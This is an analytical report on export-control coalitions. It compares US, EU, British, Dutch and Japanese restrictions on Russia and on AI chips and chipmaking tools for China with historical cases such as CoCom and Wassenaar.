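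The United States both tightened and loosened its restrictions on Russian oil in 2026. In June the administration let a temporary waiver for seaborne crude expire for the third time, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026). In October the Treasury permitted trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 2027. The sanctions blogger Mr. Sanctions (2026), in *October 9, 2026*, attributed this to high diesel prices before the midterm elections. The Treasury also extended licences for dealings with some Lukoil companies until April, according to Lester and O'Kane's *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027* (2026). These licences gave Russia money rather than technology, so they undermined the technology controls only indirectly.

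### What the EU and Britain did meanwhile

The table sets the American record beside the European one.

| Period | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| February–July 2025 | No new listings or wider export rules in response to the war | Several sanctions packages; lower price caps on Russian oil |
| August–December 2025 | Sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil; introduced and suspended the ownership rule | EU listings for the year reached nearly 900 |
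| January–June 2026 | No additions to the Entity List | Further packages around the war's fourth anniversary |
| July–September 2026 | Passed the new sanctions law | EU agreed on its 21st package, with 218 listings |
| October–November 2026 | Waived the law's new sanctions; allowed diesel imports | EU restricted trade with 15 Russian entities |

The EU figure for 2025 comes from *On Fourth Anniversary of Putin’s Full-Scale War* (2026), an updated count by the banking committee's Democratic staff. They found that the Treasury and State departments announced new Russia listings at least 32 times in each of the war's first three years and once in the fourth. *21ο πακέτο κυρώσεων κατά της Ρωσίας* (Gaveas, 2026), a HuffPost Greece report, gives the number of listings in the 21st package. The EU adopted its 16th package in February 2025, so it agreed on five more in about 17 months. The 15 entities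 in the last row all supported Russia's military industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

The Europeans also took steps they had previously left to Washington or taken with it. The G7's price cap allowed Western companies to ship or insure Russian oil only if it sold below a set price. The EU and Britain lowered their caps in July 2025 without the United States. That year the EU also sanctioned two Chinese banks and several Central Asian ones for helping Russia evade sanctions. Britain acted against suppliers of chemicals and explosives.

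In one case the United States, the leading member, asked its allies to relax their sanctions. In March 2025 the White House told Moscow that it would help restore Russia's access to payment systems for farm exports. This reportedly included reconnecting the Russian Agricultural Bank to SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. Only the EU could lift the ban on the bank's use of SWIFT, and it had not done so when the Senate staff reported in August. The United States could weaken a G7 statement, which needed its consent, but it had no vote on EU sanctions.

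The record is most complete for the EU and Britain. There is much less evidence on whether Japan, South Korea and the coalition's other members tightened their controls, left them unchanged or quietly enforced them less.

### How Russia still got the goods

Russia kept obtaining restricted technology, mostly without permission from any coalition government. It would be defection by a member if the German government licensed a sale of machine tools to Russia, and diversion through a non-member if a Hong Kong trader bought German chips and resold them there. Much of what China sells Russia is Chinese-made, so it counts as foreign availability rather than diversion.

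Most of the evidence concerns suppliers outside the coalition. New York Times reporters, cited by the Senate staff, used trade data, online listings and company registrations to study chip sellers in mainland China and Hong Kong. By July 2025 they had identified more than 130 companies that advertised immediate sales of restricted chips to Russia, several of which had already shipped some. Chinese exports to Russia of fiber-optic cables and lithium-ion batteries for drones rose sharply that summer, according to trade data and shipping records. Russia also reportedly imported eight times as many drones from Thailand in 2025 as in 2024, many of them apparently Chinese.

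The timing is consistent with the view that evaders grew bolder once Washington stopped listing them, and some Russian officials began to describe their payment methods in public. But Russia was using far more drones in 2025 and would have wanted more parts whatever Washington did. A better test would compare the prices and quantities of the 50 priority goods before and after January 2025. The Senate staff say the controls had earlier forced Russia to buy key goods covertly and at higher cost, but their examples do not show how much of that extra cost disappeared.

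Members also enforced the controls weakly. Some priority goods reportedly left G7 countries through companies that Russia's helpers had set up elsewhere, and G7 customs officers missed shipments that stricter inspection might have caught. But this weak enforcement probably began well before the United States slackened.

European measures could not fully replace American ones. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that American sanctions on a tanker reduced the amount of Russian oil it carried by more than European sanctions did. European rules still affected some foreign companies. India's largest fuel refiner said in November 2025 that it had cut its purchases of Russian crude because of an EU ban on fuel made from it.

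### Why the others did not follow

The most obvious reason is that Russia still threatened Europe. Several EU members border Russia, and its attacks on Ukraine grew heavier in 2025. These countries were not tempted to free ride and mainly needed assurance that the others were still restricting exports. They could also see that Washington was holding back to help its negotiations, which gave them no reason to think Russia was less dangerous. By contrast, the United States, the EU and Britain all eased their sanctions on Syria after the Assad government fell, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). That visible change in the target gave all of them the same reason to relax.

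Continuing the controls also cost companies in the coalition relatively little, because they had given up most of their sales of controlled goods to Russia three years earlier. By 2025 many new listings targeted traders in third countries, and each one cost European manufacturers little. Britain's position in 1957 was very different because its firms hoped for new orders from China.

EU sanctions regulations bind companies in all 27 member states, so a government that wants to trade with Russia cannot simply license its own exporters, as a Wassenaar member can. However, national authorities enforce the regulations, and some may do it badly.

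The same system is vulnerable because the EU's main economic sanctions have run for six months at a time, and every government must agree to renew them. A single refusal could therefore end them, as could have happened to Wassenaar's 64-bit limit on encryption. The EU was still adding to its trade restrictions in November 2026, so no government had yet blocked a renewal. A government that did would end the sanctions for all 27 countries and take the blame in public, which is a strong deterrent but doesn't guarantee renewal.

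The kind of relaxation probably mattered as much as any of these factors. The United States stopped updating its lists but did not resume selling Russia controlled technology. European toolmakers therefore lost no Russian orders to American rivals, and did not face the commercial pressure that usually spreads relaxation. American licence requirements also remained in force, and a government that abandoned its own controls still risked bringing its firms under them.

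For nearly two years, the coalition's European members maintained and extended their controls while its leader, the United States, did much less. This suggests that a regime need not collapse as soon as its leader does less. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States returned to the Russian market, and two years is a short time, since Britain took longer than that to break with the China embargo. Trump's October order waived the bar on lifting older sanctions, which made a fuller American relaxation easier. Such a relaxation would be a much harder test of the European controls.

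## Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China since 2022

After January 2025 the United States neglected its controls on Russia but did not resume selling it what had been withheld. It did resume sales of withheld technology to China in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell the H200, a chip far above the limit in American rules. A year later, though, Congress was close to passing a law to make two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, withhold more chipmaking tools from China.

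### Three governments and three sets of rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, so American toolmakers had to withdraw the engineers who installed and repaired machines there.

The United States could enforce the chip controls largely alone. Nvidia and AMD, the main sellers, are American, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures most of their chips, relies on American technology. The United States needed help to control chipmaking tools, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that American companies do not. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the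 Netherlands began to require them for newer immersion lithography machines and some other tools in September.

Immersion machines print circuit patterns by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin film of water. A factory can expose the same layer of a chip several times to get finer details, which is slow and spoils more chips but makes fairly advanced ones possible. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and need fewer exposures. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they have been off limits to China since 2019, as Gore-Langton reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). The most important Dutch restriction thus predates the American rules of 2022 by three years.

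No standing body coordinates the export controls of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. All three belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia is also a member and can veto additions to the arrangement's control lists. Each government writes its own list and makes its own licensing decisions. None has publicly promised to consult the others before licensing a sale that one of them has refused.

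The nearest thing to a common rule is the American foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims the right to license sales of some foreign-made machines to China. The rule can cover a Japanese etching machine whose only American part is a small controller chip, or one containing a chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American tools. In December 2024 the United States extended this claim to many kinds of chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls of their own. Exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. As in the coalition against Russia, the exemption rewarded governments for aligning their rules, and Washington could withdraw it.

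### How far the chip limit moved

American rules measure an AI chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 2022 rule covered chips that had a processing power score of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the processing power but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped considering connection speed, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and the department's rules.

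| Chip or limit | Total processing performance | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Main licensing threshold | 4,800 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review from January 2026 | 21,000 | 4.4 |
| B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | about 36,000 | 7.5 |

The relaxation began with the H20, the weakest of these chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration had told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped its sale in China. In August the administration began granting licences, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales there. This mostly restored the position of early 2025.

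The December decision on the H200 was a much larger step, since that chip has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The government would collect 25 percent this time. It did so through an import tariff, which the chips incur when they travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing on their way to China. (The Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the decision into its rules. It had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now it would consider each application on its merits. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main conditions. A seller had to show that the exports would not reduce supplies for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Blackwell chips remained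 off limits.

### Licences, deliveries and Beijing's quotas

By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records in November. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to the search company Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and to the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video platform Kuaishou.

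The records mark all these sales "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few chips had gone to China since, a quantity described as "trivial" in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

China caused much of the delay. Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws. Beijing did not let the first H200s in until August 2026, and then only under import licences granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

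This policy makes sense for a government that wants its own chip industry. A Chinese company can train its models on Nvidia chips in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia, but in China it still has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. This gives Chinese developers some of the computing power they lack while letting Chinese chipmakers keep most of their customers.

Sales rose once Beijing allowed them. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 costs about $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May.

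In the same announcement, on 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The American licences were still valid, but Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then and Beijing was still limiting imports. Either could explain the halt. Nvidia director Harvey Jones spoke only of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market.

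China rationed its own purchases, whereas the targets in most of the earlier cases bought whatever suppliers would sell, so the size of the American relaxation depends on how it is measured. Washington raised the limit more than threefold and approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it released almost none for most of the year.

### The argument over selling

Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". The H200 was a generation old, so American companies would still have better chips than their Chinese rivals. The administration also argued, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had for the H20 in July 2025, that if China could buy fairly good American chips, its developers would go on building their software around them. Every chip Nvidia sold would also deprive Huawei of a sale, and so of some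 of the money and experience it needed to catch up.

Critics reply that a large number of older chips can do the work of a smaller number of new ones. By the government's own measure, 879,000 chips as powerful as the H200 would match nearly 390,000 B200s, although using them together would take more electricity and networking. Critics also object to the buyers, and the House committee pointed out that the Pentagon had designated some of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. Finally, critics doubt that China would let itself depend on a supplier that had cut it off several times in three years.

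Beijing's import limits are the best evidence on that last point, and they favor the critics. By keeping most foreign chips out of its domestic market, Beijing is protecting Huawei's sales, which the administration hoped to prevent. But the limits also meant that China gained much less computing power in 2026 than critics had feared from the number of approvals. Beijing could still raise its quotas, which would strengthen the critics' case.

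With its charges of 15 and 25 percent, the American government was openly taking a share of sales it had previously called dangerous. CoCom's members had often suspected that American export decisions were really commercial, but they usually had no proof. The charges make it harder to persuade a Dutch minister that ASML should give up Chinese orders for security alone.

### A deadline for allies

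Many members of Congress wanted stricter controls on the chips the president was releasing and on allies' chipmaking tools. A bipartisan group of four senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026.

Supporters of the MATCH Act point to a gap between American and allied rules. American toolmakers may not sell to or service advanced Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors often may. China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing by ASML, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for the bill. CSIS describes the complaint as one about an uneven playing field for American producers.

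The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would deal with this gap in stages. The Commerce and State departments would have 60 days to list the tools and Chinese factories that the bill covers. As soon as the bill became law, they would start asking each ally to stop selling the covered tools anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's. Allies would also have to stop selling almost any equipment to the listed factories and stop servicing equipment there, which includes training staff, updating software and advising remotely.

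If an ally had not adopted such rules after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to directly control exports by that ally's companies. It could claim authority over any machine with any American content, or cut off the American components that the machine needs.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines. The factories it covers include those of Huawei, China's main chipmakers, such as SMIC, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Covering the equipment makers would stop those on the blacklist from replacing American parts with European and Japanese ones.

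The bill's own test of foreign availability is hard to meet. A tool the bill does not name is exempt from the countrywide ban if China and the other targeted countries already make enough comparable tools to meet 75 percent of their demand. "Comparable" means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to buy the tool as the market leader's product, so a Chinese machine that worked, but more slowly than ASML's, would not count.

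A House committee considered a gentler version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Condition for an extension | The ally is taking concrete steps to adopt the controls | The same |
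| If an ally later weakens its rules | American controls return within 60 days | The same |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions combine an inducement with a penalty. An ally that adopts matching rules keeps control of its own exports but loses that control if it later weakens the rules. In the threshold model, this penalty for selling should keep a reluctant supplier complying, provided Washington is willing to impose it. The Senate bill also describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable route, but it provides no money for incentives.

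The act would also restrain the United States. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that any administration can now change the controls on tools when it likes, whereas a law would be very hard to undo. This should give some reassurance to allies that worry about giving up sales only to see Washington trade the controls away. The House version would expire after five years, so the reassurance would last only that long.

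### Into the defense bill

In July 2026, the MATCH Act's backers moved to attach it and two chip bills to the annual defense bill. The act might have waited a long time for its own vote, whereas Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

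The previous year, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill. This time a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. In November it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. According to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance won the three bills support from both parties. The Toshiba scandal had a similar effect in 1987.

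Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Success was still uncertain a few days later. IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027.

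The defense bill text that House Republicans released on the evening of 8 December included a measure restricting exports of chipmaking tools to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the measure was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China may currently buy. The House could vote within days, but the bill had not yet become law.

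The measures on chips would limit further relaxation more than they would reverse what Trump had already done. They would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, but not sales of H200s, which the United States was still licensing case by case. They would also require companies to track their chips and give Congress a say over advanced chip exports. Chinese companies would need a licence to use such chips remotely, which could affect the foreign data centers where Beijing wants them to keep their H200s.

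### Dutch and French resistance

The Dutch government spent most of 2026 trying to stop the MATCH Act while presenting itself as a dependable partner. On 23 June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to lobby against the bill. While there, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. The United States had launched it in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. The European Commission joined on the same day as the Netherlands.

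These moves were compatible because Pax Silica mainly concerns what its members buy from China, while the MATCH Act concerns what they sell there. Joining Pax Silica did not oblige the Dutch to refuse ASML any licences. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet hoped that a good record on security would convince Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch also worry about servicing. If ASML stopped maintaining its machines in China, factories there would gradually fail, including some that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances sold around the world. In 2025 carmakers ran short of parts within weeks when China blocked exports of chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia.

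In public, though, Dutch ministers have talked mostly about sovereignty. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His first aim was to get the act out of the defense bill, because being attached to that bill made the act much more likely to pass.

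The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. Beside him, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe should show solidarity with a member under economic pressure, without naming the United States. The French trade minister had said that all of the EU's instruments were available, which would include its law on retaliating against economic coercion, but that France would not "react impulsively". *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports these remarks and draws largely on Reuters and Bloomberg. Chinese state media have an interest in stressing quarrels among the allies, but the Dutch government's actions show that the quarrel is real. Sjoerdsma also dropped out of a royal visit to Qatar to return to Washington on 9 December (*Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om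 ASML-exportbeperking*, Nieuws.nl, 2026).

This resembles the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, because Washington again wants to override allied governments' decisions about their own companies. But this bill would give allies several months to act first, and the three countries already have most of the same controls on the most advanced tools.

### Refusing to tighten and defecting

An ally defects when it permits sales that it had agreed to stop. It refuses to tighten when it keeps its existing controls and rejects new ones. ASML's machines show the difference:

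| Machine | Dutch policy | Under the Senate's MATCH Act | What defection would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | No sales to China | No change | Licensing any sale |
| Newer immersion DUV | Licence required since 2023 | Banned, with servicing | Approving sales to advanced factories that the rules were meant to stop |
| Older immersion DUV | Licence required since 2024 | Banned, with servicing | Dropping the licence requirement |

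The distinction matters for the claim that a leader's relaxation spreads. The Dutch were unwilling to copy all of the American rules in 2022, nearly three years before Washington licensed the H20 again, so the renewed chip sales cannot have caused that reluctance. The distinction may not matter much to an American toolmaker that loses an order, or to a Chinese factory, which can use an older immersion machine either way.

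There is no public sign that the Netherlands or Japan has reversed its controls since the American relaxation. The last Dutch changes expanded the controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for two older immersion lithography models that the United States had been controlling, and in April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment. Both steps came before the American relaxation, so they do not show how the Dutch reacted to it, but the government has kept them in place. In June 2026 American officials accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published any evidence for it. In November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "there is no leakage".

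Sales figures are harder to interpret. According to ASML's annual reports, China provided about 14 percent of its sales in 2022, 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. The share fell to 29 percent in 2025, and Chen reports that ASML expected about 20 percent for 2026. ASML's Chinese business grew fastest just after the Dutch controls began and shrank after the United States started to relax. One would expect the opposite if allies had been following the American example.

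The earlier growth does not prove that the Dutch were lenient. Chinese factories were buying machines early because they expected stricter controls, and many wanted them for ordinary chips, which the rules allow. Sales to China also surged at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, and at American toolmakers such as Lam Research, which suggests that Chinese demand was the common cause. Total sales cannot show whether officials have become more generous with licences, which is how the allies weakened the China embargo in the 1950s. Showing that would require evidence of which models went to which factories, and little of it is public, especially for Japan.

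The allies kept their controls steady because they did not face the commercial pressure that normally spreads a relaxation. The United States relaxed its controls on chips, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a company that competes with Nvidia. ASML lost no orders to American rivals because of the H200 decision. American controls on tools stayed in force, as did the threat to withdraw the exemption of December 2024.

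American chip sales could still weaken allied cooperation by making Washington's requests look hypocritical, as the grain trade did in 1982. Hypocrisy has not been a prominent complaint so far. The Dutch, French and EU officials quoted by Xinhua and Chen object to the act's extraterritorial reach, and none mentions the H200. They may be saving the argument for private talks, or may think that raising it would only encourage Congress to ban the chips as well.

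A clearer sign of movement came on 25 November, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing. Their joint declaration reaffirmed the value of consultations between the two countries on export controls. It gives China a regular opportunity to ask for machines, although it did not release any. The opportunity comes when the Dutch are angrier with Washington about export controls than they have been for years.

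## What the cases share, where they differ and what held coalitions together

The United States was the leading member in all eight cases and loosened its controls first in four. There is good evidence in only one of those four that another member loosened its controls in response.

| Case | Who moved first | What the others did | Measure of erosion | Outcome | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
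| China embargo, 1950–57 | Britain, May 1957 | Other allies followed, Japan within about two months; the United States waited 14 years | Exceptions rose from 4% to 39% of China's recorded imports from members, 1954–56 | CoCom survived with a shorter common list | Followers first |
| Détente, 1969–79 | Japan and Britain asked in 1968; Washington began to relax in 1969 | American and allied exceptions rose together | Approved exceptions rose from $11 million (1967) to $214 million (1977) | CoCom survived with weaker discipline | Common cause |
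| Grain and the gas pipeline, 1980–87 | United States, which resumed grain sales in April 1981 | Refused the pipeline ban in 1982 but helped tighten CoCom | Four governments openly defied the ban | Washington withdrew the ban after five months; CoCom became stricter | No cascade |
| End of CoCom, 1990–96 | Several members at once | Adopted an American proposal within five weeks | 30 of 120 list entries deleted in July 1990 | A successor without a veto | Common cause |
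| Encryption, 1998–2000 | Germany and other members | Washington announced its own relaxation two weeks after Germany's general licence | The agreed limit lasted two years | Most private sales became free | Followers first |
| India exemption, 2008 | United States | China sold Pakistan more reactors from 2010 | Five more Chinese reactors for Pakistan | The suppliers' group survived and tightened its most sensitive rules | Leader first |
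| Russia, since 2025 | United States | The EU and Britain kept tightening for nearly two years | New American measures fell from about four a month to none for six months | European controls grew | No cascade |
| AI chips and tools, since 2025 | United States, August 2025 | No known Dutch or Japanese reversal in 16 months | American licences for 879,000 chips | Congress is trying to tighten both sets of controls | No cascade |

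Several of these labels are debatable. Détente would count as "leader first" if Mastanduno is right that allied requests for exceptions followed American ones. The Indian case could almost count as "followers first", because Russia had sold India fuel against the rules in 2001 and China was planning its reactors before the exemption existed. In both cases where followers moved first, a change that affected leader and followers alike also contributed, the Korean armistice in one and the growth of the internet in the other. The two most recent cases may not be over.

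Taken alone, the grain embargo of 1980 is a "followers first" case. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, describes how quickly it failed. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the European Community, Canada, Australia and Argentina promised to limit their sales. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons that year. By the time President Reagan lifted the embargo, the United States was nearly alone in observing it. Grain is not a technology, but this is the clearest case in the record of members defecting one after another, with the leading member the last to give up.

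Relaxation spread fastest where members could sell the same goods to the same buyer, as with machinery for China in 1957, grain in 1980 and encryption software in 1999. In the two recent cases, allied firms lost no orders to the American relaxation. The Indian case fits neither pattern, because China was not competing for the Indian orders and the exemption helped it mainly as a precedent.

### Vetoes, meetings and binding law

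CoCom's veto over exceptions worked best after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it backed up the members' agreement to approve no more exceptions for Soviet buyers. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no such veto, so in 1998 the United States could only protest when a German company sold China a chipmaking machine that an American company had been forbidden to sell.

How strictly a veto limits sales depends on the government that holds it. In the 1970s the United States blocked more sales than any other member but also obtained about half of all exceptions. Some sales never faced a veto, including those of many special China items in the 1950s.

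A less obvious benefit of regular meetings is that they help members act at the same time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. When Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools months after the United States, Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile machines.

Game theory suggests another benefit of meetings. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) treats joint sanctions as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can last if w ≥ c/b, where c is what a country loses by restricting its own trade, b is what it gains when its partner does the same, and w is the chance that the two will face such a choice again. If a country loses 6 from its own restrictions and gains 10 from its partner's, that chance must be at least 60 percent. A similar condition, q ≥ c/b, applies to the chance q that a country knows its partner's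 past conduct. So meetings should help if they make future dealings likely or past conduct visible.

Wassenaar's meetings did little to show members what the others were exporting, because members shared so little information. Meetings of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at least let members question China about its reactor sales to Pakistan, but China kept building the reactors.

The EU is the best example of binding law because its members cannot license exports that its sanctions on Russia forbid. CoCom, however, lasted 44 years without a treaty. A law may also bind less than it appears to, as when President Trump waived the new sanctions in the Graham Act before they took effect.

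### The list, the threat and the number of suppliers

*Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after the members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. The China embargo, which covered much of ordinary industry, had already failed. This is fairly good evidence for short lists, but a short list is not enough to hold a coalition together. The encryption limit Washington won in 1998 was a single narrow rule, and it lasted two years. The controls on Russia are very broad, yet the EU has kept extending them without losing a member.

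Fear of Russia is the most likely reason for that, just as the fading of the Soviet threat best explains the end of CoCom. But the allies also considered the Soviet Union dangerous in 1982, when they sold it pipeline equipment. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, yet it has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019.

Nobody else makes those machines, so no competitor can supply them instead. But concentrated supply does not prevent the supplier's own government from relaxing its controls. Only the United States and Japan made true supercomputers in the 1990s, and Washington still loosened its limits under pressure from industry. Nvidia's lead in AI chips did not stop the United States from licensing exports of the H200 either.

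### What the leader offers, threatens and gives up

Some allies lose more than others when they restrict exports. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven losses if it wants allied controls on AI technology to last. In 2023, Japanese policymakers and executives worried about companies that rely heavily on Chinese customers. Uncertainty over whether Nvidia would keep selling to China has since made American requests less credible.

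The 1950s give Park's argument some support. Britain issued its first ultimatum over the China embargo after American aid to Western Europe had fallen by about two-thirds. The Soviet offer to Argentina shows that the target can pay too, so compensation may have to exceed what the target offers.

Washington has often compensated allies with exceptions, which require no spending but weaken the denial. The Biden administration let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send embargoed technology to their own factories in China, as long as it was below the most advanced level. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes this as putting the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

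Allies sometimes stay in a coalition despite losses. The American ownership rule of September 2025 applied to Nexperia, which is Chinese-owned. The Dutch government took control of the company, and China responded with the export ban that left European carmakers short of chips. Tan (2026) complains in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that Washington left its allies to cope alone. The Dutch nevertheless kept their controls on chipmaking tools.

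Tan suggests that allied governments invest together in chip assembly outside China. More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips now go to China for assembly, testing or packaging. The first country to move its supply chain normally bears extra costs while others keep their access to the Chinese market. If the allies moved together, none would face that disadvantage alone. Tan also suggests a much cheaper step, which is for Washington to consult its allies before it changes its rules.

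Extraterritorial pressure has both held coalitions together and nearly split them. The American exemption for countries with similar controls helped build the coalition against Russia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden administration official as saying that the Netherlands agreed to limit its chip technology exports only "under significant duress". France's foreign minister said that the 1982 pipeline ban might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Pressure seems to work better when an ally can avoid it by writing its own rules in advance.

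It can also become less effective with use. When the United States restricted satellite parts in this way, foreign manufacturers began to design American components out of their products. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, though other causes may have contributed.

A leader can sometimes persuade other members by making sacrifices itself. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accepted an end to exceptions for its own companies as well as everyone else's, and the other members went along. But in the 1950s the United States gave up all trade with China, far more than it asked of its allies, and they still abandoned the embargo because they doubted its purpose.

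Relaxation may still harm a coalition by making an ally's sacrifice seem pointless. Tan points out that making an H200 requires ASML's most advanced machines, which the Netherlands has, at a high cost to itself, refused to sell to China. If Washington sells China the chips those machines help to produce, the Dutch may wonder what their refusal was for. Dutch ministers have not made this argument in public.

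### What the sanctions studies found

Political scientists have tested a few of these features on larger samples of economic sanctions. Their results apply only partly to technology denial regimes, because sanctions usually aim to change a government's behavior, while denial regimes mainly aim to keep it from obtaining a technology.

*Coercive cooperation* (Martin 1992) uses 99 cases since 1945 and examines four in detail, including the pipeline ban and the high-technology controls on the Soviet Union. One statistical model, an ordered probit, ranked cooperation on a four-step scale, and another counted the countries that took part. Cooperation was higher when the leading country adopted measures costly to itself and when an international institution was involved. Martin reasons that a leading country would find it more embarrassing to go back on its threats and promises to allies after adopting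 such measures or making a commitment through an institution.

The estimates were rough because each country that joined made others more likely to join, which made the final number of participants hard to predict. In every example Martin gave, the 95 percent confidence interval for that number extended down to one.

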